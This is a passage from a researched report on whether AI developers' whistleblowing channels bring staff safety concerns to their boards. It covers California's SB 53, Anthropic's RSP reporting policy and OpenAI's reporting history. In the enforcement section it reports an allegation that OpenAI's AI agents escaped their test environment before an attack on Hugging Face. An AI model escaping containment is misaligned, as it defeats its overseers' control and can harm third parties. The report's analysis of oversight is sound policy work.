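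A lawsuit by the employee is probably the greater deterrent. The burden of proof is the same as under section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. A court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and must consider how retaliation might discourage other staff from reporting. The company cannot suspend that order by appealing. An employee who wins can recover legal fees.

Luskin objects that the Act does not specify other remedies, such as back pay or compensation, and that it lets companies send these disputes to private arbitration. She adds that a dismissed employee may also be able to sue under California's long-standing ban on firings that violate public policy, which has none of SB 53's thresholds.

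The Act is much weaker when a company fails to inform its directors. The Attorney General can seek the penalty of up to $1 million if a large developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report a critical safety incident, or breaks its own framework. The penalty does not cover failing to run the anonymous channel or share the quarterly file, because those duties are in the Labor Code. A covered employee could perhaps ask a court to enforce them, since the Act allows legal fees for a successful action over any violation of section 1107.1, but employees have no way to see what the directors receive. A director could easily notice that no file had arrived and ask for it.

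A developer's framework must describe the "internal governance practices" that ensure its procedures are carried out. If the developer voluntarily promises in the framework to show directors the reports from staff every quarter, or within a week for urgent ones, breaking that promise is a failure to comply with the framework and exposes the developer to the larger penalty.

### The legal framework and the voluntary one

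Every large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework must explain, among other things, how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, uses outside assessors, protects model weights, responds to incidents and manages risks from models it uses internally. The company decides most of the content, but METR notes that its published commitments are legally binding. An employee can therefore report that the company skipped a promised test without showing that anyone was in danger.

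A company's voluntary safety policy can be separate from the framework that SB 53 requires. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. If the voluntary policy promises a step that the legal framework omits, skipping the step does not in itself break SB 53. An employee who reported only that "we broke the Responsible Scaling Policy" might therefore have no protection under the Act. That would change if the company had publicly claimed to have taken the step, because SB 53 bans materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. An employee would benefit from finding the relevant passage in the legal framework before reporting.

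A large developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. During that period, a researcher who sees a colleague skip a test may not be able to tell whether the company has broken its framework or amended it without yet publishing the change.

Vague wording causes similar trouble. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that its framework appeared to require. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and that it had complied with the law. An employee deciding whether to report would have faced the same ambiguity. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists how detailed the frameworks should be among the choices California is making as it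 implements the law. Binding frameworks give companies a reason to prefer less detail, since employees can report them for breaking any precise commitment.

### Which developers must comply

Sources disagree about which companies SB 53 covers. The Institute for Law & AI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers on 26 January 2026, and only OpenAI as a large one. In a summary it updated in July, METR names OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, and says there are others.

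A company must meet two tests to count as a large frontier developer. The easier one to check is whether the company and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year (2025, for 2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all exceeded this several times over. xAI's own revenue is smaller, but SpaceX's revenue now counts toward the total because SpaceX, as xAI's parent, is an affiliate.

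Computing power is harder to check from outside. The developer must have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Developers know their own figures, but most do not publish them, which probably explains why the Institute for Law & AI counted so few in January. Anthropic has published a framework for SB 53, which is good evidence that it considers itself covered, and METR's list is the more plausible one for late 2026. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI should all be running the anonymous channel and sharing the quarterly file. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon easily pass the revenue test, but there is less public evidence of how much computing power each has used to train a single model.

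SB 53 does not protect everyone who works for a covered company. California's Labor Code generally protects people who work in the state, which leaves out Google DeepMind's researchers in London.

### Enforcement so far

California does not appear to have publicly imposed a penalty under SB 53. Its largest case against an AI developer rests mainly on older laws. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face, which he called the "predictable result" of a culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The title page of the complaint cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The unfair competition law lets the state sue over business practices that break other laws, so the state can also use it to sue over a breach of SB 53.

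California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped their test environment. It is not publicly known whether any employee reported those signs through the SB 53 channel or a quarterly file mentioned them. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. A court order or settlement could in principle include a better route for staff to reach directors, which the Boeing settlement was partly meant to provide.

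Other companies may face questions too. When Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, his office said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law and invited people with information about similar incidents to come forward (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He also said his office was looking "very closely" at Anthropic (TheWrap, *Rob Bonta*). Ganz and Koch write that the office has announced plans to hire an AI expert, which it will need in order to judge technical warnings from company staff.

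From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish a yearly report with anonymised totals of the staff reports the office has reviewed. These will be the first official figures, but they will not show how many employees used their company's internal channel or whether the company told its directors. No developer has to publish that information, so a company's failure to share quarterly files with its directors could go unnoticed for years.

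### Whether other rules reach directors

Several other laws, bills and agreements cover frontier developers, and most are stronger than SB 53 in some respect. However, SB 53 is the clearest about whether a staff concern must reach directors.

| Rule | Position in late 2026 | Must staff concerns reach directors? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Yes, at least once each quarter |
| EU Whistleblowing Directive and AI Act | In force | No |
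| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, with four major developers signed up | No, though a board committee may oversee severe risks |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | METR's summary mentions no such duty |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027, with audits from 2028 | METR's summary mentions no such duty |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Federal bill | No |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026, voluntary | Press accounts mention no such duty |

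The EU Whistleblowing Directive requires companies with at least 50 workers to run an internal reporting channel and to have an impartial person or department follow up on reports. It protects many people SB 53 leaves out, including contractors, shareholders and non-executive directors. It also protects people who go to the press in some circumstances. Since August 2026 it has also covered breaches of the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess severe risks and report serious incidents to the European AI Office. But the person who handles a report can investigate and close it without informing the board.

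The EU's Code of Practice explains how developers can comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI have signed its safety chapter, while Meta has declined to, according to METR. Signatories commit to keep channels open for reporting concerns, to remind workers of the whistleblower policy every year, and not to retaliate against those who take information about severe risks to the authorities. They must also assign responsibility for overseeing such risks, for example to a board's risk or audit committee. Such a committee would have good reason to ask about employees' concerns, but nobody is required to pass employees' reports on to it.

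METR describes New York's and Illinois's laws for frontier developers as similar to SB 53, but with incident reports due within 72 hours instead of 15 days. It mentions an internal process for bringing staff concerns to company leaders only when describing California's law, so the other two states may not have copied the quarterly duty. According to the Institute for Law & AI, New York's general whistleblower law already covers some contractors and protects warnings about significant harm to even one person.

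From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they followed their frameworks and to assess their internal controls. If a company promises in its framework to inform directors about staff concerns, the auditor could look for evidence that it did. Nobody outside the company can currently do this in California. The company must publish a summary of the audit, so a failure to inform directors might become public. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

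Proposals in Congress have concentrated on protecting employees from retaliation. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) calls Grassley's bill the strongest of the federal proposals. It would protect employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, with no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage. An employee who had warned about OpenAI's test environment before July would have a much better chance of qualifying under that wording than under SB 53's. The bill would protect reports made within the company as well as to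 the government, and would stop companies from forcing these disputes into arbitration. It would not require companies to set up a reporting channel or tell their directors anything. In August 2026 both the bill and the amendment were still proposals.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is broader but weaker. The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed it, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes it as a statement of principles that voluntarily commits the signatories to "robust internal controls". The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that it also provides for an outside auditor and a board committee. Such a committee could receive staff concerns, but OpenAI and Anthropic already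 had one for safety. Neither news report mentions a duty to bring those concerns to the committee, and a company that ignored the accord would face no legal penalty.

Federal law could also override some of California's rules. President Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws, and under its own terms SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. In late 2026, a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated privately became public. Rob Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, writes that the bill would bar states from requiring developers to publish safety plans and tests, obtain independent evaluations or report incidents. Anthropic has since said it will rewrite the part that overrides state law.

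Wiblin's list does not include staff reporting, so the Labor Code sections might survive such a bill, but they would cover much less. An employee can report a breach of the published framework only because state law requires the company to have one and follow it. Without that requirement, the quarterly file would contain only reports from covered employees who believed there was a catastrophic risk, and the product engineer who noticed a skipped test would have no breach of SB 53 to report.

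## Anthropic's policy for reporting breaches of its safety framework

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, separate from the framework SB 53 requires. Staff who think Anthropic has broken the policy can report it through a dedicated channel. Since February 2026, the company has promised to update its board every quarter on all the reports it receives, including those it finds baseless. Managers still receive and investigate almost all of them first.

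The Responsible Scaling Officer is the executive who carries out Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July. Under the policy, this officer approves decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts, interprets the policy in doubtful cases, and handles reports of breaches. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's co-founders, held the role in December 2025.

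### How a report moves through the company

The detailed procedure is in a separate document, the *RSP Noncompliance Reporting and Anti-Retaliation Policy*. Anthropic (2026) released the current version to staff in February and posted it publicly on 24 March.

An employee can start with an informal talk, which does not count as a report. This suits a researcher who has noticed a skipped test but does not know whether the policy required it. But the board's quarterly updates cover only reports, so if the researcher is told the skipped test is fine and drops the matter, the directors may never learn that anyone asked. A researcher who still has doubts after the talk should file a formal report.

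Employees can submit formal reports by email or through an anonymous hotline. The Integrity and Compliance team manages each case, so someone other than the investigator has a record of it. This makes it harder for an investigator to let a complaint lapse. But the team is part of management, and if it decides that a report is about something other than the Responsible Scaling Policy, the promises about board updates may no longer apply.

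The Responsible Scaling Officer investigates unless the reporter names another senior leader. Anthropic sets no deadline but commits to investigate promptly, correct any breach it confirms, and document the report and its findings.

The quarterly update to the board covers reports of potential noncompliance "whether substantiated or not". If Anthropic determines that a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk, it must notify the board promptly and may also tell the public.

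In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic does not commit to answering the person who reports a breach. SB 53's monthly updates would go only to people whose reports qualify under that law.

### What changed between 2024 and 2026

In 2024 an Anthropic employee publicly described how the channel worked at the time. An internal link led to a two-page policy and then to an outside reporting platform, which staff could open from a personal device or after leaving the company. The platform issued a random password so that an anonymous reporter could return to read and answer messages. The employee conceded that if only one person could have written a report, the company could do little for that person beyond promising not to retaliate.

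Reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was Sam McCandlish at the time. Anyone who distrusted him could report to the board instead, through Daniela Amodei. Another participant in the discussion objected that this would be little help to someone with a complaint about the chief executive, who is Amodei's brother. The employee replied that they would probably email a different director in that case, and offered to suggest adding that option.

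The policy stayed private for about another year and a half. In November 2025, Anthropic said in a survey for the Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that grades AI companies on safety, that its whistleblowing policy was not public and that it expected to share more soon. It published the noncompliance policy the next month. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), an early assessment by a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, found that reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer went to Anthropic's president. That is again Daniela Amodei, who sits on the board. Her seat met a requirement in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, then in force, for a way to escalate such reports to at least one director.

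| | 2024, by an employee's account | December 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default recipient | Responsible Scaling Officer | Responsible Scaling Officer | Responsible Scaling Officer |
| If the reporter distrusts the officer | The board, through Daniela Amodei | No separate option that AIWI mentions | Another senior leader |
| If the report is about the officer | The board, through Daniela Amodei | The president, Daniela Amodei | At least one director |
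| Informal inquiries | Not part of the procedure described | Not yet introduced | Yes |
| Regular news to the board | Not described | Substantial cases and overall trends | All reports, each quarter |

Reporting became easier in 2026. An employee can ask a question without starting a case, and can avoid the Responsible Scaling Officer without accusing him of anything. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, issued in February 2026, removed the officer's discretion over which cases to include in the quarterly update to the board. Under version 2.2, he chose which were "substantial" enough, so the board might never learn of a report he rejected. Version 3.0 did not specify how much detail the directors get, and a line reading "four reports, none substantiated" might satisfy the policy.

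By the employee's account, anyone who distrusted the officer could once take a concern to the board. The framework now guarantees that a report will go to a director only if it concerns the officer's own conduct, and that director can be an executive. Someone who wants a non-executive director to read a concern can still write to one, but no published procedure requires the director to act on the letter.

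Two other changes attracted less notice. Version 2.2 required the officer to tell the board promptly about any breach that posed a material risk, however it was discovered. The newer text ties this duty to reports, so it does not clearly cover a serious breach that managers discover themselves. Anthropic had also promised to periodically release information on internal reports of potential breaches, but Version 3.4 does not include that promise.

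### The officer's conflict of interest

A report about a launch will often question something the Responsible Scaling Officer did, because the officer and the chief executive make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. If a researcher reports that the two of them approved a model on the basis of an incomplete assessment, the officer would by default investigate his own decision. He also has the authority to interpret the policy, so he could conclude that it permitted what he did.

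*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the October 2024 version, also criticized the procedure for the main decisions, which it said amounted to little more than letting the chief executive and the officer decide. It argued that procedural checks had become much more important because Anthropic had replaced some fixed requirements with case-by-case arguments that a model was safe. The commentary called for strong outside audits.

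Because the officer approves deployments, an employee can frame a report about a deployment as a report about his conduct. Under the framework's wording, this entitles the employee to a recipient on the board instead of the default one. The report should say explicitly that it concerns his conduct. If it mentions only "the launch decision," someone else will have to judge whether the rule applies.

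The option to report to another senior leader is of limited help. Anthropic has blacked out the names of these alternative recipients in the public copy of the policy. Staff can presumably see the names, so they may still be able to report, but outsiders cannot judge how independent the recipients are. The Responsible Scaling Policy guarantees only that one of them is an executive who does not report to the officer. That executive could still report to the chief executive and have a strong interest in the launch. The rule that brings in a director covers complaints about the officer, but no similar rule covers complaints about the chief executive.

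The condition for prompt notice creates a further delay. Suppose a researcher reports on 1 March that a risk assessment left out a bad test result, and the model is due for release on 15 March. The investigation takes six weeks. Even if it fully confirms the complaint, Anthropic has no duty to alert the directors until mid-April, unless a quarterly update happens to be due before the release. If the investigator wrongly rejects the complaint, or accepts it but considers the risk immaterial, the directors receive only the quarterly update. Waiting for a finding spares directors false alarms, but the investigators may be under pressure to launch the model.

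### Another way for criticism to reach the directors

Staff concerns can also reach Anthropic's board through the company's Risk Reports, although Anthropic does not present these as a whistleblowing channel. The reports, published every three to six months, assess how dangerous its models are and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic asks staff to criticise each draft. Once the chief executive and the officer have approved a report, they must promptly send it, with the internal feedback, to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

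A researcher who writes in that feedback that a section omits a failed test can therefore reach directors without anyone first confirming the complaint. The Trust also sees the feedback, whereas under the framework, the quarterly updates on breaches go only to the board. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, so a researcher's comment could lead to one.

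The directors normally get the internal feedback after the decision, unless the board and the Trust must approve the report themselves. The framework does not guarantee that critics can stay anonymous or that the directors will see each comment in full. Version 3.0 assigned the criticism to "separate internal reviewers", but the current text only requires Anthropic to solicit comprehensive internal feedback, which could come from colleagues of the people who wrote the draft.

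Anthropic appears to have let outsiders see internal criticism of this kind. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company gave METR an unredacted draft of a critique by its Alignment Stress-Testing Team, which looks for flaws in the company's safety arguments. However, this was a pilot, and a team whose job is to find flaws takes less risk in doing so than an engineer who objects uninvited.

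Fewer employees can now check a complete Risk Report for misleading statements. Version 3.0 of the framework promised the unredacted report to all staff with ordinary clearance. Since July, Anthropic has had to share it with at least 200 employees and give the rest a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic explained that some sensitive information needs tighter control as the company grows. This is a reasonable security measure, but employees can't report a misleading passage about information withheld from them.

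### What version 3.0 left to report

The noncompliance channel covers only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, so when Anthropic rewrote that policy in February 2026, it also changed what staff could report through the channel.

Version 2.2 required a matching set of safeguards for any model that reached certain levels of capability. If Anthropic could not put them in place, even temporarily, it had to withdraw the model or, if the problem was security, delete its weights. It also had to pause training of any equally capable model until its security was good enough. A researcher who saw such training continue would have had a clear breach to report.

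Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the rewrite dropped the pledge to pause. The framework now requires a delay in two situations. Both involve highly capable models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff or double the pace of AI progress. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, all competitors with such models can make strong arguments that they have contained the risks. Outside these situations, a researcher who thinks a model is too dangerous to release may have no breach to report, even if colleagues agree.

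Other parts of the framework are also hard to breach. Anthropic must publish a roadmap of safety goals, but it calls these public goals rather than hard commitments, so missing one is not a violation. When a Risk Report describes a safeguard, the company must either keep the safeguard as described or track and report noteworthy changes, generally in a later Risk Report. If an engineer finds that someone has switched off a monitoring system, managers can reply that they will disclose it in the next report, which might be months away.

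The range of reportable concerns also narrowed. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 removed radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations, although cyber had never been a formal category. A warning that a model would help criminals hack into hospitals' computer systems would therefore usually have to go through another channel. Version 2.2 also promised ways for staff to raise broader issues, including the overall risk of the models, but version 3.4 does not. The current procedure has no clear place for an employee's concern that Anthropic followed every rule and still built something too dangerous.

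The policy still imposes several firm duties. Anthropic must keep its protections against chemical and biological misuse at least as strong as they are now, so weakening the filters that block such requests would be reportable. An employee who publicly defended the policy's rewrite gave other examples of serious violations, including knowingly putting misleading content in a Risk Report, hiding too much from outside reviewers, and proceeding without board and Trust approval when the policy requires it.

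Breaches like these are in one respect easier to prove than breaches of the old rules, which might have required a researcher to show that a model had crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic (2026), announcing version 3.0, admitted that its thresholds had been more ambiguous than it expected. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not establish that they were dangerous, and longer laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had come out. Whether a Risk Report left out a known test result is much simpler to determine, and the answer is harder for an investigator to explain away.

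### Anthropic's reasons and outside reactions

Anthropic defended the rewrite mainly by arguing that one company cannot control the risk from a whole industry. It said that if it paused while less careful developers continued, they would set the pace and Anthropic would lose the ability to do safety research on advanced models. It also argued that the strictest safeguards might be impossible without government help, which the political climate made unlikely soon. Anthropic chose not to define the higher standards loosely enough to meet them easily because it thought this would defeat their purpose.

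Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, mainly because dropping the pledge makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. They came to see it more favourably because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and an earlier clause had let it lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them. They preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. But they warn that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

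That warning matters for staff reports because, when a company mostly assesses itself, employees are among the few people who can tell whether an assessment is honest. Anthropic relies on them for this in at least one place, since the framework notes that employees who see the unredacted Risk Report can object if the public version hides too much. The rewrite therefore made staff reports more important, but it also removed the most consequential promise whose breach staff could have reported.

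AIWI broadly approved of the December 2025 policy. It called Anthropic the second major AI company to publish such a policy, after OpenAI, and the first to do so without pressure from a scandal or a regulator. It also welcomed a commitment to monitor the policy and have insiders and outsiders review it. AIWI found it unclear how far the policy covers research partners and evaluation organisations. They seem able to use the channel, which would be valuable because SB 53 mostly leaves them out.

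It also questioned the legal basis for the policy's statement that the law protects staff who raise these concerns internally. Violating the voluntary policy does not in itself violate SB 53, so someone who relies on the statement and then loses their job might have only the company's promise to enforce.

### What is known about reports and outcomes

Anthropic does not appear to have published how many reports the channel has received, how many it substantiated, or whether it has ever sent the board a prompt notice. During its 2025 review, METR asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the documents behind it. AIWI writes that Anthropic informally shared some information about the channel's use as part of that review. AIWI has urged the company to publish such figures regularly.

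The only breaches that Anthropic has described in detail are four from the framework's first year, which it disclosed in October 2024:

- it finished a set of evaluations three days late;
- it replaced some of the tests named in the policy without updating the policy;
- it left basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities out of some evaluations;
- it had not designed the evaluations in one area to show the safety margin that the policy required.

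Anthropic found these breaches in its own review, judged that they posed minimal risk, and did not say whether a staff report had led to any of the findings. It dealt with the late evaluations partly by extending the permitted interval from three months to six, and it dropped the precise margin because it could not measure one reliably. Both changes may have been sensible, but they show that a correct report of a breach can lead to a looser rule. The board has to approve such changes, so directors would see the new wording, though not necessarily any complaint that prompted it.

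Even a published count of reports would be hard to interpret, because a low number could mean that employees settle most concerns openly, that they distrust the hotline, or both. The employee who described the channel in 2024 wrote that they would normally just post a concern in an internal chat. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits the company with a relatively strong but still inadequate safety culture. Figures on how many reporters chose to stay anonymous would help show whether distrust keeps people away.

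No later version of the noncompliance policy appears to be public. Version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy kept the February paragraph on reporting word for word. Anthropic handles other misconduct and breaches of law under broader internal policies, which AIWI described in December 2025 as not yet public. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* page mentions a whistleblowing and anti-retaliation policy for staff, but the company does not seem to have released the policy's full text. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether a concern outside the Responsible Scaling Policy, such as one about cyber misuse, would reach a director under these policies.

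## OpenAI's routes to the board, from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's reporting policy covers far more than Anthropic's. Staff can use it to raise concerns about almost any aspect of the safety of the company's models, whether or not anyone has broken a rule. But it does not commit OpenAI to telling its directors about any particular concern. The earliest published version dates from October 2024. In the year before that, staff who wanted to tell the directors something mostly had to find their own way to reach them.

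### What executives told the board in 2023

In November 2023 OpenAI's board had six members. Three were managers at the company: chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, came from outside.

One safety matter reached the outside directors by chance. The journalist Keach Hagey writes in *The Optimist*, her 2025 book on Altman, that Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. An outside director learned of the test from an employee in a hallway, after a long board meeting at which neither Altman nor Brockman had mentioned it.

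Sutskever testified in an October 2025 deposition for *Musk v. Altman* that he had sent the three outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting his executives against each other. Most or all of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo in a self-deleting email because he feared a leak. He did not show it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

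Accounts conflict over who started these conversations. Sutskever testified that the outside directors had asked him for the memo. Murati told staff in 2024 that she had never approached the board and had only answered directors who contacted her, giving them criticism Altman already knew about. Toner said on a podcast that year that two executives began telling the board about their experiences with Altman in October 2023. She also said Altman had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes.

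On 17 November 2023, Sutskever and the outside directors dismissed Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, then threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their seats. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the old board had acted within its discretion and had dismissed Altman because it no longer trusted him, not because of concerns about product safety. The full findings are not public. Toner claims that some of the distrust came from what Altman had told directors about safety. If so, the distinction between distrust and safety concerns is less clear than the summary suggests.

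The executives' concerns reached directors who had the power to act, and no manager screened them first, but the directors had little means of checking them. Sutskever testified that he had relied on Murati for events he had not seen himself, and that he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge. He also called the process rushed. Outside lawyers could have interviewed the executives in confidence before the vote, which would have given the directors something to show the staff afterwards.

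Along with the review's findings, the new board announced that it would create an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. The company opened the hotline, called the Integrity Line, in April 2024 (OpenAI, 2026).

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the OpenAI team that studied how to control AI systems more capable than people, also took a concern to directors in 2023. His account comes from a June 2024 podcast interview, and he has not repeated it under oath in public testimony. He says he wrote an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its model weights and research secrets. He shared it with colleagues and some of the company's leaders, who mostly found it useful. A few weeks later, after a serious security incident, he sent the memo to a couple of directors. They questioned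 management about security, and human resources then gave him a formal warning for going to the board.

OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024. The main official reason was a leak: he had shared a brainstorming document with three outside researchers, after removing what he considered sensitive. He says the company also told him that it was dismissing him, rather than warning him again, because of the security memo. *OpenAI #8* (Mowshowitz, 2024) argues that, if this is true, OpenAI punished him for whistleblowing and treated its own board as an adversary from which it could hide important information.

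An OpenAI spokesperson told the *New York Times* in July 2024 that the security concerns Aschenbrenner had raised, including with the board, did not lead to his departure. She added that the company had dealt with the 2023 incident and told the board about it before he joined, which does not fit his account of the order of events. His dismissal may also have had another motive. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*, which relays a report by The Information, describes him as an ally of Sutskever and places the dismissals after an internal power struggle. The second researcher, Pavel Izmailov, had worked on AI reasoning and, for a time, on safety.

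Five people told Reuters that other employees had taken similar security concerns to OpenAI's leaders and board since before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*. One complaint was that anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects. Some of these employees concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. In August 2026, one of Reuters' sources said, the executive Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work. In October, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI told Reuters that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show that its security programme is working.

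The Reuters report makes it more believable that Aschenbrenner's memo described a real problem, but it doesn't establish why OpenAI dismissed him. It also suggests that warning directors about a danger may change little for years, even when several people do it.

If Aschenbrenner is right about the first warning, OpenAI objected to who received the memo, since leaders had already read it without complaint. He had little legal protection because SB 53 did not exist yet, and California's general whistleblower law would have helped him only if he reasonably believed that the weak security broke some law.

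### The "Right to Warn" letter and the exit agreements

Two months after Aschenbrenner's dismissal, 13 current and former AI company employees published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Seven were former OpenAI employees, four were current OpenAI employees who signed anonymously, and the other two were a current and a former employee of Google DeepMind. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough, because they mostly cover illegal acts and many dangers of AI were not yet regulated.

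They asked AI companies to accept four principles. Under the second, which concerns boards most directly, companies would provide a "verifiably anonymous process" for current and former employees to raise risk-related concerns with the board, regulators, and an independent organisation with the right expertise. On a plain reading, no manager would screen a concern before it reached the directors. The independent organisation would also have been able to judge a technical report, which most directors cannot do.

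In return, the signatories accepted that once such a process existed, staff should use it before going public. Until then, they wanted companies not to retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other routes had failed. Their remaining principles were a culture of open criticism and an end to agreements that forbid former staff to criticise a company over risks.

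OpenAI responded that staff already had ways to raise concerns, including the hotline. This was true, but the hotline did not meet the letter's request, because OpenAI ran it and had not publicly promised that the directors would receive the reports.

The request about agreements responded to a May 2024 report by the news site Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it and to keep that promise secret. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later signed the letter, left without agreeing. He said he had expected to give up equity worth about 85% of his family's wealth.

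Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave the company similar powers. His signature does not prove he had read the clause, so what he knew is still disputed. OpenAI said it would not cancel anyone's vested equity, and released former employees from the promise unless the company had made a matching promise to them.

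A cautious person could read a promise not to criticise the company as covering a letter to the board about the chief executive, even though the promise does not mention directors. It also silenced people when they had least to fear from a manager. In July 2024 anonymous whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements discouraged staff from reporting to regulators too. OpenAI answered that its policy protected employees' right to make such reports. In the version of the policy it issued that October, OpenAI (2024) stated that it did not prohibit anyone from reporting to the SEC or other agencies.

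### Which concerns OpenAI treats as misconduct

OpenAI (2026) published the current version of its Raising Concerns Policy on 12 January 2026. The policy divides reports into misconduct and AI safety concerns. OpenAI handles the two very differently, so an employee's wording can determine whether anyone investigates.

Misconduct includes breaches of law or company policy, such as fraud, harassment and retaliation. An AI safety concern is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society. OpenAI's examples include weak safeguards, gaps in the launch process, and noncompliance with its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework.

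A skipped safety test could fall under either heading. An "intentional" breach of an internal safety policy is misconduct, while an accidental breach of the Preparedness Framework looks like a safety concern. A researcher who notices a missing test often cannot know whether someone skipped it on purpose. Citing SB 53 would help, because the law requires OpenAI to follow its published framework, and OpenAI counts any breach of AI safety law as misconduct, even an accidental one.

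The policy covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to OpenAI, a much larger group than the covered employees under SB 53. But contract workers must report to their own employer first unless the concern involves OpenAI's employees or is an emergency. The "Right to Warn" signatories wanted to include former employees, but the policy protects them only in the EU, where the law requires it.

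An employee can report suspected misconduct to a manager, Compliance, human resources, the legal department, the security investigators or the Integrity Line. For safety concerns, OpenAI recommends ordinary discussion at work first, but employees can also go to Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time. Neither list includes directors or forbids approaching them, and OpenAI promises not to retaliate against people who raise concerns in good faith. But a researcher who approached directors today, as Aschenbrenner says he did in 2023, would find no sentence in the policy explicitly allowing it.

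### How a misconduct report moves

OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days. It then checks for conflicts of interest and gives any credible allegation to an investigation team, usually from Compliance, Employee Relations or security. The investigators collect documents, interview the people involved and decide whether someone has broken a law or policy. They discuss the findings with human resources and others who need to know, then take them to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome. The employee who made the report should get an update within 30 days unless there are special circumstances. For some complaints, including those about retaliation, OpenAI may follow up with the employee again 30 to 45 days after the case closes.

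At the start of this process, OpenAI "may" notify the audit committee, depending on how serious the allegations are. Someone in management judges this, and the policy lacks the thresholds for automatic notice that many listed companies use.

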